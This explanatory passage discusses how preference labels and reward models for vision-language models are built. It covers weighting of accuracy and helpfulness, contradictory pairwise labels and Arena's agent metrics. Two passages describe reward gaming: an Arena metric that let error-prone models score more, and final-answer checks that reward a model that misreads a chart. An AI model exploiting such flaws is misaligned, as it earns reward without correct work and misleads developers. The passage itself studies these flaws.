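Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score answers on six criteria, including accuracy and helpfulness, and decide how much weight to give each one. They did this instead of averaging the scores, which can hide a visual error, as it can with VLFeedback's ratings. Giving accuracy too little weight would also hide such errors.

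The second rule resembles the instructions for LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers. It helps keep answers accurate but can reward answers that contain almost no information, which may worsen the loss of coverage that often follows preference training.

The third rule gives the most sensible choices here but can produce contradictory labels. If three answers score 10, 9 and 8 for accuracy and 2, 5 and 9 for helpfulness, the second beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't fit all three labels. Training only on pairs in which the preferred answer is at least as good on both criteria would avoid the conflict but discard many realistic comparisons.

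Another option is to train with separate rewards for accuracy and helpfulness. Developers can then see which one is changing and adjust the balance, but they still have to set the weights, and the GPT-4o update shows how a new signal can disrupt that balance. Segment-level corrections avoid much of the trade-off because an annotator can remove the invented bench and keep the useful detail.

Arena now supplements votes with measures of what happens during a task. Its leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, tracks signals such as retries, file downloads and users' disapproval. These measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. One originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to give credit for getting things right the first time.

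For questions with a definite answer, developers can replace preference labels with an automatic check. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that checking only the final answer misses errors in the reasoning, so a model could misread a chart and still earn the reward. They consider reward models most important where no such check exists. If developers use automatic checks where they can and reward models elsewhere, preference labels will increasingly come from open-ended tasks such as captioning, where length had its largest effect on users' votes.
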